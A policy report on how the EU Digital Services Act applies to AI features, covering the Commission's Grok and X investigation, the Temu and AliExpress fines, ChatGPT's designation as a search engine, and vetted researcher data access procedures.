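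*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that at least 23,000 of the images Grok produced were child sexual abuse material. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated this number from a sample, but it was counting sexualised images of children. Some of them might not meet the legal definition of abuse material, though even a small fraction of 23,000 would be serious.

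X first blamed its users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. As criticism grew, the company admitted to "lapses in safeguards". By 14 January, it had announced changes to stop the @grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, but no changes to the chatbot itself, according to *Digital Services Act as AI governance* (Yaşar, 2026).

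### Is a chatbot a "related system"?

X is a designated service, but the chatbot Grok was not when the images appeared. Article 34 could therefore cover Grok only as part of X or as one of X's "related systems", a term the Act does not define.

Yaşar finds good reasons to count Grok as one. Article 34 expressly includes algorithmic systems, and under a recital, providers should examine all those that may contribute to the risks. Users can publish Grok's pictures on X directly from the chatbot. When xAI bought X in March 2025, Musk announced that the two would combine their data, models, computing power and talent. Recital 118 of the AI Act is also based on the assumption that the DSA's risk rules apply to models built into designated services.

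The argument against applying the DSA to platforms' own AI features is that legislators designed it for companies that carry other people's content. A picture that a platform's own chatbot makes and posts does not fit that design well. The algorithms mentioned in the Act's recitals are mostly recommender and advertising systems.

Whether Grok counts as a related system matters more for how the images are made than for how they spread. X must deal with illegal images on its network whoever made them. If Grok is a related system, X must also assess how the chatbot and the model behind it work, and may have to build safeguards into both. The case for classifying the version inside X this way is strong, because the company put the chatbot in users' feeds. The case is harder to make for the separate Grok app, because people can use it without opening X.

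X seems to have taken a narrower view. Vergnolle compared its three published yearly risk reports with how X and Grok are integrated, and found that none of the reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. If platforms can decide which of their features to leave out, the yearly assessment may miss the newest and least tested ones.

### What the Commission is investigating

The Commission had been asking about Grok for months before the scandal. In September 2025, it sent X a request for information that included questions about antisemitic posts by @grok that summer. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, as the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced. The full press release, which the news site IT-Online reprinted, lists the articles together, but they correspond roughly to these questions:

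| Provision | Question for the investigation |
|---|---|
| Article 34(1) and (2) | Did X diligently assess the risks of building Grok into its service, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to people's well-being? Did it do so before deploying functions with a critical impact? |
| Article 35(1) | Did X take adequate measures to reduce those risks? |
| Article 42(2) | Did X send the Commission an ad hoc risk assessment report? |

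The press release's citation of Article 42(2) may be a mistake, because that provision concerns reports on content moderation, while the duty to send risk reports to the Commission is in Article 42(4). The substance of the allegation is still clear. It may also be the easiest to prove, because it depends on whether X sent an ad hoc report before the launch, while the reasonableness of X's safeguards is open to argument. X could still reply that it had not expected a critical impact.

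The Commission also extended a case it opened in December 2023 to examine whether X had assessed all the risks of its recommender systems. The extended case covers X's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok, which could select posts for millions of people who never use the chatbot. The Commission does not need to show that Grok is a related system in this case, because Article 34 lists recommender systems as a factor that every provider must consider.

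While the case is open, the Commission can question witnesses, inspect X's premises and accept binding commitments. It can also order interim measures if X does not make meaningful changes. National authorities can no longer enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches, but the Irish regulator is assisting the Commission because X has its EU base in Ireland.

The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle called it a "critical stress test" for the law. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week, and she asks whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The ban has the advantage of applying whether or not a chatbot is part of a large platform. But her doubt is reasonable, given how long these cases take. The Commission took 19 months from opening its case against the marketplace Temu to fining it, and 28 months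 for AliExpress. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come between August 2027 and May 2028.

### The two fines for poor assessments

The Temu and AliExpress cases are the first decisions on what counts as a poor risk assessment. They concern marketplaces for goods rather than chatbots, but the same article of the Digital Services Act applies to AI features.

On 28 May 2026, the European Commission fined Temu €200 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act's risk assessment rules. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives three reasons. Temu's 2024 assessment relied on general information about online shopping and lacked specific evidence about its own service. The assessment also seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products, and it did not properly examine how recommender systems and paid influencers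 could spread those products.

The Commission checked Temu's own account with a mystery shopping exercise, in which an independent testing organisation bought products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers it bought failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had detachable parts that could choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities supplied further evidence.

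Temu called the fine disproportionate. The company said the decision concerned its first assessment and "does not reflect the current state of our systems", according to NTD's *EU Fines Temu $232 Million*. The Commission did fault the 2024 assessment, but investigators also considered an interim report from 2025.

The fine for AliExpress was larger, at €550 million, because the Commission found that the company had failed both to assess its risks and to reduce them (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 20 July 2026).

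CDE Almería, an EU documentation centre in Spain, sets out the findings in more detail. AliExpress overestimated how well it detected illegal products and did not realistically compare the number of its moderators with their workload. It relied on a single quantitative indicator, which did not show whether banned products came back in a similar form. In the Commission's tests, AliExpress recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. Sellers could also avoid strict checks by listing a product in the wrong category.

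AliExpress also called its fine disproportionate and said the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework", as Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. The company was reviewing its options. The Commission had reduced the fine partly because the DSA was new, a reason that will apply less in later cases.

Each company had to submit a plan to correct its failures, Temu by 28 August and AliExpress by 20 October. The Board for Digital Services gives an opinion on each plan, but the Commission decides. In the case that led to X's 2025 fine for breaching transparency rules, the Board found some of X's proposals insufficient, and the Commission accepted the plan after further clarifications.

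These decisions suggest that the Commission might expect a network with a chatbot to test its own product, not just rely on general research on how chatbots fail. The Commission might also give little weight to a count of blocked requests if users could get the same picture by rewording them. An honest assessment would also have to cover whether the network has enough staff to prevent major harms. Vergnolle cites press reports that Grok's team for this work had only two or three people for most of 2025.

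### Preliminary findings on TikTok and Meta

The Commission's more recent cases against TikTok and Meta concern AI more directly, but have only reached preliminary findings. As under the AI Act, the company can inspect the file and reply in writing before the Commission makes any decision. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

On 6 November 2026, the Commission published preliminary findings about "For You", the stream of videos that TikTok's recommender picks for each user. If someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the algorithm treats this as interest and shows more of them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* calls these patterns "rabbit holes" and warns that they can harm mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults. The Commission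 preliminarily found that TikTok neither adequately assessed this effect nor did enough to reduce it, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). These findings are separate from the preliminary findings of February 2026, which concerned infinite scrolling, autoplay and notifications.

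The findings against Meta, published on 3 December, concern scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Millions of these advertisements were shown billions of times in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest that they had made money from an investment. Users who clicked usually reached a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details.

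The Commission's preliminary view is that Meta did not sufficiently assess such tactics, or how likely and severe the harm was. Meta had identified scam advertising as a risk, but the risk stayed largely unchanged across its first four yearly reports. In the Commission's view, Meta also failed to adapt its defences against fake accounts that posted these advertisements in bulk, and gave users inadequate tools for reporting them. The Commission suggests that Meta verify advertisers and exchange warnings with banks. Meta can now respond to the findings.

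On the same day, the Commission accepted legally binding commitments from Meta in a separate case. Meta will simplify its tools for reporting illegal content and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026). These commitments do not settle the case about scam advertisements.

If the Commission confirms its view of Meta, a company will have to show that it has learned how the scams work and changed its defences, because naming the same risk every year will not satisfy Article 34.

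### What the risk reports reveal about generative AI

The Board for Digital Services reviewed the published reports of 23 platforms and two search engines for its second yearly overview, which covers February 2025 to February 2026. The overview mentions generative AI under almost every kind of risk. Marketplaces cite fake reviews, and TikTok cites AI-generated sexual images of real people. Instagram lists "AI kissing apps" and nudification tools as new trends, and Google considers the risk that offenders could use generative AI to get instructions for abusing children.

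In the examples the European Board for Digital Services quotes, companies mostly describe generative AI as something that users misuse. Outside organisations and researchers more often raise concerns about the platforms' own AI features. Stiftung Digitale Chancen, a German digital rights group, told the Board that AI tools built into social media were rapidly increasing the amount of sexualised deepfakes and child abuse imagery. Independent researchers warned that built-in AI features could spread false health information. The Board also notes concerns about how chatbots affect minors' mental well-being. It quotes only a selection of what companies wrote, so some may have written more about their own chatbots than these examples show.

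Companies also use AI to reduce risks, especially by finding illegal content. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the Board concluded in its first overview, from November 2025, that AI in moderation can both create risks and reduce them. Automated filters can check far more posts than people can, but they may misread jokes, dialects or context.

Critics want the reports to examine the platforms' own choices more closely. Vergnolle found that X discussed protecting minors mostly as a matter of checking ages and controlling who can join. X acknowledged that people who share child abuse material work hard to evade detection, but still rated the spread of this material as a "low risk item". A German federation of women's counselling centres told the Board that platforms often analyse abuse only within their own service, although stalkers and violent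 partners use several services and also act offline.

The later reports have not necessarily improved on the first ones. *From First to Second Iteration*, by Liberties and EPD, two European organisations that work on civil liberties and democracy, examines how platforms assess risks to elections and public debate. It describes the second round as "a consolidation rather than a step in a learning process". The organisations want platforms to examine how their basic design contributes to the risks and to publish measurable indicators that outsiders can use to check whether safeguards work. One such indicator could be how often Grok refuses test requests for undressed pictures of people, provided that X runs the same test each year and publishes the method.

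## When does a chatbot count as a search engine or a platform?

Grok can fall under the Digital Services Act as part of X. A stand-alone chatbot is subject to the Act's strictest duties only if it counts as a search engine or an online platform itself. Otherwise, the Act does not require its provider to assess how the service affects elections or teenagers, however many people use it. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, its first designation of a chatbot.

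The Act fits chatbots awkwardly, as it does Grok's pictures, because it regulates intermediary services, which carry, store or index other people's content, whereas a chatbot writes its own. Tobias Mast, a researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026), considers the designation reasonable. He adds that even ordinary search engines are a special case under the Act, and that some of its provisions do not fit chatbots perfectly.

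### The definition of a search engine

The definition in Article 3(j), which Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* reproduces, has four parts:

- The service is an intermediary service.
- Users can enter queries on any subject, as a keyword, voice request, phrase or other input.
- The queries serve to search "in principle, all websites", or all websites in a particular language.
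- The service "returns results in any format" in which users can find related information.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which bakeries in Lyon open on Sundays. The chatbot searches the web, reads several pages and writes a paragraph with links. The question counts as a query, and the paragraph counts as a result because a result can take any format.

The chatbot may not be able to reach every website, because some block it. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) points out that Google also indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, and that the words "in principle" leave room for such gaps. The paper also cites recital 119 of the AI Act, which describes a chatbot that searches the web and combines the results into a single answer as one way of providing a search engine.

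The first part of the definition, that the service must be an intermediary service, is the hardest to satisfy. The Act lists three kinds: conduits that only transmit data, caches that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosting services that store it at a user's request. It does not assign search engines to any of them. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that search engines are hosting services because they store queries to personalise results, and that ChatGPT stores prompts in a similar way.

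The legal scholar Philipp Hacker and colleagues, whom Lorente and Gardhouse quote, object that chatbot users request information from a model but hardly provide any, and that the model produces the text. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a company can lose its status as a host by giving up its neutral position, for instance by promoting users' content. Writing the content is a larger departure from neutrality. This is a good reason not to treat OpenAI as a mere host of ChatGPT's answers, but a weaker reason not to call ChatGPT a search engine, because the Act treats search engines as intermediaries even though they do not fit neatly into any of the three groups.

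### The case for and against including chatbots

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues for including chatbots because people use them for the same purpose as search engines and on a similar scale. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a finding that ChatGPT searches the web for 46% of queries.

Chatbots may also be replacing search engines. According to Verfassungsblog, publishers expect their search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, and users click through from chatbots 95.7% less often than from traditional search. Publishers have a stake in the forecast, and a publishers' trade group publicized the click-through figure. But Lorente and Gardhouse cite separate research that found Google users who saw an AI summary were about half as likely to click on a link as those who didn't.

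Verfassungsblog goes too far in treating this displacement as evidence that a chatbot meets the legal test. Designation depends on whether the service fits the definition and how many users it has. Harm to publishers is a reason to want chatbots covered, and once designated, a provider must assess it as a risk to media pluralism.

In *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025), Joan Barata, a visiting law professor at Católica University in Porto, argued against classifying ChatGPT as a search engine. He said only some of its features are strictly search, and he wanted to distinguish tools that help people search from those that deliver elaborate answers, even if the answers began with a search. Article 3(j) of the DSA offers little support for that distinction because it covers results in any format. His point about features is stronger, since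 people also use ChatGPT to write code or talk about a divorce.

Barata also warned that transparency duties could raise privacy problems. Much of what auditors and researchers want to see on a social network is already public, but a chatbot conversation may contain someone's medical history. A chatbot's content rules are also harder to inspect, because developers build some of them into the model without writing them down. These problems call for care in applying the duties, but they don't affect whether a chatbot counts as a search engine.

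### Why not a platform?

Under Article 3(i), an online platform is a hosting service that stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. An ordinary chatbot conversation does not meet this definition because only the user sees it. Lorente and Gardhouse think that even a ChatGPT conversation shared through a link does not qualify, since users cannot find it in a public directory.

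They reach a different conclusion about custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. Users can publish these for others to find, which in most cases makes this part of ChatGPT a platform. But how many people use custom GPTs is unknown, so it is unclear whether this part alone would pass the threshold of 45 million users.

The label could also affect who is liable for a chatbot's answers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, notes that platform law generally protects companies from liability for what their users upload. Calling ChatGPT a platform might have implied that its answers are other people's content. OpenAI would still have had trouble claiming this protection, because the EU's exemption for hosts covers only information that users provide.

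### The designation of ChatGPT

When the Commission designated the first services in 2023, an official said ChatGPT was more likely to come under future AI legislation, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts its first set of designations*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. Search engines must publish their average monthly users in the EU at least every six months, and ChatGPT search's numbers rose quickly. The first two counts below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

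| Reporting date or period | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| As of 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| Six months to March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| Six months to September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| Six months to March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| Six months to September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The Commission's list of designated services gives ChatGPT 159.1 million users, more than three times the threshold. The same list gives Bing 119 million and Google Search 364 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). ChatGPT had already passed the threshold in the count OpenAI published in October 2025. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Commission still hoped to finish its assessment by the end of March. The assessment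 took five months longer than that.

For a search engine, the Act counts people who submit a query and see indexed information in reply. OpenAI therefore counts only users of its search features. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, because the chatbot automatically determines when to search. The choice of method made no difference here, but it would decide the outcome for a chatbot with 60 million users if only 30 million of them received answers based on a search. If a developer makes its chatbot search more often, more people count as search users even though they ask the same questions. PPC Land notes that the Commission publishes companies' figures without endorsing their methods.

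The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* explains in two sentences that ChatGPT responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", which makes it a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. According to Mast, the decision itself had not been published by early September. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with the Irish media regulator.

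The additional duties begin in January 2027. OpenAI must assess and reduce systemic risks, give vetted researchers access to data, and report on content moderation twice a year. It must also undergo a yearly independent audit, though companies select their own auditors, as Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) notes in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. If publication takes as long as it did for the first designated services, the public will not be able to read OpenAI's first risk assessment until about spring 2028.

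OpenAI will also need a public archive of advertisements. According to PPC Land, the company began showing ads to some European users in August 2026, initially choosing the ads by conversation topic, general location and device type. The archive could show, for example, whether advertisers are targeting conversations about debt or weight loss.

The duty to assess new features before launch may be harder to apply. Slaughter and May (2026) observe that generative AI services change rapidly through model updates and new features, and providers have little guidance on these assessments. A new model can change ChatGPT's answers without changing its interface, so OpenAI will have to decide which updates are likely to have a critical impact.

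OpenAI said it was preparing to comply. Its spokesperson told PYMNTS that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA" (*ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*). The company thus accepted the search service label for ChatGPT search, while the Commission's announcement names ChatGPT as a whole.

### Is ordinary chat covered?

The difference in wording matters because many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether it would treat search and conversation as one service or two, and whether separating them would leave gaps.

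According to Politico's reporting, which Stan summarises, the designation leaves conversations largely uncovered. If a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the Act should cover the answer. It may not cover a follow-up discussion of whom to vote for, although that discussion is more likely to influence the vote.

Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and ChatGPT without web access does not search any, because it answers from its parameters. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it still works like a search engine, since the model learns from much of the internet and retrieves facts from its parameters much as a search engine retrieves pages from an index. But answering questions on many subjects does not make something a search engine, since a printed encyclopaedia does that too.

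A better argument for covering ordinary chat relies on the duty to assess a service's "related systems", a term that also matters for Grok. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function could be such a system, and that even if it is not, OpenAI must examine how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. In its announcement, the Commission also claims the power to investigate the functionalities behind the service and "where applicable, any related system".

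Vermeulen and Lemoine compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated under its full name because of its social network, not its messaging service. The comparison can also support the opposite view, since it suggests that the strictest duties may not cover every part of a designated service. But Snapchat's private messages come from its users, while the same model writes ChatGPT's answers whether or not it searches.

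The Commission therefore has good grounds to examine the model. If training made it favour one political party, for example, the bias could appear in search answers as well as ordinary chat. The Commission's case is weaker for harms that arise only in long conversations without a search, such as a teenager's growing dependence on the chatbot. The announcement includes harm to minors and to mental well-being among the risks OpenAI must assess, but it gives the same list for Reddit and Roblox, so the list is weak evidence of how far the duty extends into chat.

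### Other kinds of chatbot

The Commission has not declared that all chatbots are search engines. While it was considering ChatGPT, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it would have to analyse language models on a "case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online. In *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, Burges Salmon expects providers of other assistants that search the web to study the ChatGPT decision closely.

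An AI answer box inside a large search engine is the easiest case. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, are part of Google Search, which is already a designated service, so they need no designation or user count of their own. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the Act's data access rules to investigate whether these summaries draw readers away from news sites.

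A chatbot inside a messaging app is harder to classify. WhatsApp's designation is based on its Channels feature, which lets people and organisations broadcast to the public and had 51.7 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot that answers only in private chats is probably outside that designation, unless it also affects what people see in Channels. But if it searches the web, it could separately count as a search engine once it has enough users.

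Companion apps, in which a chatbot plays a friend or fictional character, often fall outside both definitions. An app that does not search the web is not a search engine under Article 3(j), and private conversations do not make it a platform. *Standalone AI chatbots test limits of European online child-protection regimes* (Figueiredo and Brandstätter, 2025) describes the Act as leaving stand-alone chatbots in a "regulatory grey zone" and mentions Character.AI among the providers under scrutiny. An app that lets users publish characters for strangers to talk to looks more like a platform, for the same reason as custom GPTs. Its provider would still not have to assess systemic risks unless the app had 45 million monthly users in the EU. An app with half a million teenage users could do serious harm while remaining far below that threshold.

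The same threshold excludes small chatbots that do search the web, though they still have the Act's general duties for search engines, as ChatGPT did before its designation. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* estimates that the company's chatbot service, Duck.ai, had 0.6 million monthly users in the EU in mid-2026, with a margin of error about as large as the estimate. The company counts its search engine separately, at 22.2 million. The combined total is well below the threshold, but a larger company with 30 million users on each service, few of whom used both, could stay out of the top tier if the services were counted separately.

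## What data can independent researchers get from platforms, and how?

Researchers used to study social media with free tools that companies offered voluntarily. X, then called Twitter, ended free academic access to its API in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires designated services to give researchers access to data, though no equivalent right exists for AI models as such. The article provides one route to public data and another to data that only the company can see.

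| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Non-public data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible on the service, in real time where technically possible | Internal data, such as what users saw, results of product tests and moderation records |
| Who qualifies | Independent researchers, including those at non-profits | Researchers affiliated with a research organisation |
| Purpose | To understand systemic risks in the EU | The same, or to assess how well the company reduces them |
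| Who decides | The company, supervised by the Commission | The national coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base |
| In use since | 2023 | 29 October 2025 |

On both routes, researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, request only the data they need and keep it secure. Vetted researchers must also promise to publish their results free of charge, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). Neither route requires researchers to be based in the EU.

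### The public route and the fine on X

Researchers who want public data apply directly to the company, which may not welcome their findings. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to this data. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee made the decision public in January 2026, presenting it as evidence of censorship.

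*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the Commission's findings on how X handled researchers' applications for data. For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024, its acceptance rate was 4.7%. Only three employees, all part-time, assessed applications. X often asked for more information on one point and then refused the application on another. It sometimes took more than a month to reply, but gave applicants two weeks to answer its questions.

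X also interpreted the law narrowly. It refused researchers who had no institution or worked outside the EU, and steered rejected applicants towards paid access. Successful applicants got the same data that any customer could buy for $5,000 a month. The Commission rejected all of these restrictions.

X and the Commission also disagreed about the requirement that researchers use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X's approach would have excluded, for example, a study of how propagandists target elections around the world, because the study was not exclusively about Europe and examined how people use X instead of how X works. The Commission held that studying users and content is relevant, and that data from other countries can help researchers understand risks in the EU.

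The Commission told X to drop these restrictions, provide free API access without undue delay, let researchers apply for larger quotas, and stop prohibiting independent data collection. On 15 July 2026, it approved X's plan for making these changes, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026).

Meta and TikTok are also under investigation. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that both had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. AliExpress avoided a decision on this point by making binding commitments in June 2025, which included improving researchers' access.

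Application procedures differ widely between companies, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a September conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Bruns reports elsewhere that X rejects about three quarters of applications for public data, while TikTok approves about three quarters. But approval does not guarantee useful data. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes TikTok's research API as "mysteriously incomplete and buggy".

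### Scraping and the courts

Researchers can avoid a faulty API by scraping, which means using software to collect information from web pages. Companies commonly forbid this in their terms of service. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had scraped posts for its research on hate speech, but a US federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024. According to Marsh and Seiling, Facebook threatened the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in 2021.

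In the X decision, the Commission stated that a contractual ban on independently collecting public data directly contradicts Article 40(12). Marsh and Seiling read it to mean that eligible researchers do not need permission to scrape, since waiting could itself cause an undue delay. Researchers must still protect any personal data they collect. A platform might detect and block them, in which case they would have to show that they qualify.

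The decision binds only X, but it shows other companies how the Commission interprets the law. It gives researchers a strong argument if a company sues them in Europe, but it protects them less against a lawsuit in the United States.

Researchers can sue a company that refuses them data. Before the German election of February 2025, two civil society organisations sought public data from X in a Berlin court. The court ordered X to provide it, and X challenged the order. Hogan Lovells' *Who gets to see inside?* (2025) describes X's opposition as an early sign of the resistance researchers may meet. A dispute over election data can easily outlast the campaign. Researchers can also complain to the Commission or a national coordinator, but the Commission looks for systematic breaches and does not rule on individual refusals.

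### The vetted route, step by step

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for researchers to get non-public data from platforms. It is a delegated act, a law in which the European Commission fills in the details of another law.

Researchers first have to work out what data exists. Each company must publish a catalogue of the data it holds, including data about the risks in its yearly assessment. The catalogue doesn't have to be complete, and researchers may request data it does not list.

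The lead researcher then applies through an online portal. The application must:

- show that every team member belongs to a research organisation and is independent of commercial interests
- disclose the project's funding
- describe the data, the research and the time it will take, and explain why the data is necessary
- identify the risks to privacy and security, and the safeguards against them
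- include a commitment to publish the results free of charge.

Researchers who could get similar data elsewhere must explain why it would not be good enough, for instance because a public API is unreliable. Ireland's national coordinator, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, tells researchers to check first whether public data would meet their needs (*Vetted Researcher Data Access*).

Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or the one in the country where the company has its EU base. The coordinator in the researchers' country can give only an initial assessment. The coordinator in the company's country, which for most of the largest platforms is the Irish regulator, makes the decision and may consult independent experts and data protection authorities.

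If the coordinator approves the application, it sends the company a reasoned request, which obliges the company to provide the data. The request states when access begins and ends and what safeguards apply. The coordinator publishes an overview on the portal, so other researchers can see what their colleagues obtained.

The company can ask the coordinator to change the request only on the grounds that it does not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. Under the European Commission's rules, commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal, but they can justify stricter conditions for access.

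If the company disagrees with the coordinator's answer, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator can decline to take part. If mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands. The company can go to court at any time, and in Ireland it may have to appeal quickly if it thinks the researcher is not entitled to any data, according to Mondaq's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*.

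| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The coordinator sends a reasoned request or explains its refusal | 80 working days from the application; it can set a later date if it gives reasons |
| The company asks for changes | 15 days from receiving the request |
| The coordinator decides on the changes | 15 days |
| The company asks for mediation | 5 working days from that decision |
| The two sides agree on a mediator and begin | 20 working days from the request for mediation |
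| Mediation ends | At most 40 working days from its start |
| The company provides the data | The date in the reasoned request |
| The company confirms to the coordinator that access has begun or ended | 3 working days |
| The researchers publish their results | A reasonable period after the research ends |

van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, calculates that the process can take 150 working days. His total leaves out the time for requesting mediation and choosing a mediator. With those steps, a disputed application can take about eight months even if everyone meets the deadlines, and a researcher on a one-year contract would have little time left to use the data.

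The coordinator also decides how the researchers will work with the data. The company might send them a copy, or they might have to use a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system where they can analyse the data but not take it away. The system's operator must give each researcher a separate login, record who accesses what, and supply enough computing power. The company must explain what the data means, and it cannot ban standard analysis software unless the reasoned request includes that restriction.

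### An example application

Suppose a team at a German university wants to study a search engine that has its EU base in Ireland and shows AI-written answers above its ordinary results. The team asks whether fewer people opened news sites during an election campaign because of these answers. This question concerns two risks in Article 34, harm to elections and harm to media pluralism.

The team requests data from an A/B test in which the company switched off AI answers for a random group of users. Comparing searches with and without an AI answer would be misleading if the search engine shows the answers mainly for simple factual questions, after which people rarely click on anything. The delegated act lists A/B test results among the data that researchers can request.

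The team also has to justify how much data it wants. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups of equal size is:

searches per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of searches that lead to a click on a news site, and d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. The formula gives the team roughly an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If the share is about 60% for news-related searches and the team wants to detect a drop of one percentage point, it needs:

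16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01² = 38,400 searches per group

The team asks for 40,000 searches per group, only one from each user. This is a tiny part of the search engine's records, and nobody can use it to reconstruct a person's search history.

| Field | Why the team needs it | Privacy protection |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user's test group had AI answers | To compare the two groups | No account number |
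| Week and country | To relate searches to the campaign | No exact time or location |
| Topic of the search | To separate election questions from other news | The company assigns a topic from a fixed list |
| Whether an AI answer appeared, and which version of the feature produced it | To see when the feature was active and whether an update changed the result | No information about the user's device |
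| Websites cited in the answer and listed below it | To see which news sites the user could have opened | Only the site's name, not the full address of the page |
| Whether the user opened a news site, another site or none | To measure the effect | No record of later browsing |

The team may also want to check the answers for errors, which requires the wording of the questions. That wording can identify users even after their names are removed. In 2006, AOL released search records with numbers in place of names, and reporters identified one woman from her searches. The team could limit this part of its request to questions that at least 50 people typed in the same words, but it would then miss unusual questions, on which the AI may be more likely to make mistakes.

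A similar dispute has arisen under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires Google to share anonymised search data with rivals, including some AI chatbots. The Commission replaced a safeguard based on how often a query occurs with one based on the query's length and the entities it contains, such as names. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* describes this as a meaningful technical improvement but identifies remaining weaknesses. Google called the privacy protections "dangerously ineffective", according to MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU ‘overreach’*.

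Google says recipients must run a search engine with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU, so the university team cannot get data this way. But Google's programme lets a rival request a free 1,000-row sample or a larger synthetic one before buying the full data, and that idea is worth copying. The university team could use synthetic records to test its software before it handles real searches.

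Searches about political parties can reveal people's political opinions, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The application must therefore identify a legal basis for using this data, and a data protection impact assessment would help show that the team has considered the risks. The team proposes to work in a secure processing environment and export only tables in which each figure covers at least 50 people.

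The team sends the application to the German coordinator, which forwards it with an initial assessment to the Irish coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán. The documents should be in English, since Coimisiún na Meán accepts only English and Irish. If the company objects that the records would reveal how it ranks websites, the Irish coordinator can use the secure environment to protect that information without refusing access.

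### What has happened since October 2025

By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, mostly for data from social media platforms. The topics included illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). On 16 September, Bruns noted from Weller's talk that coordinators had not approved any. The normal limit of 80 working days had by then passed for all 49, so coordinators must have refused or delayed every application that researchers had not withdrawn.

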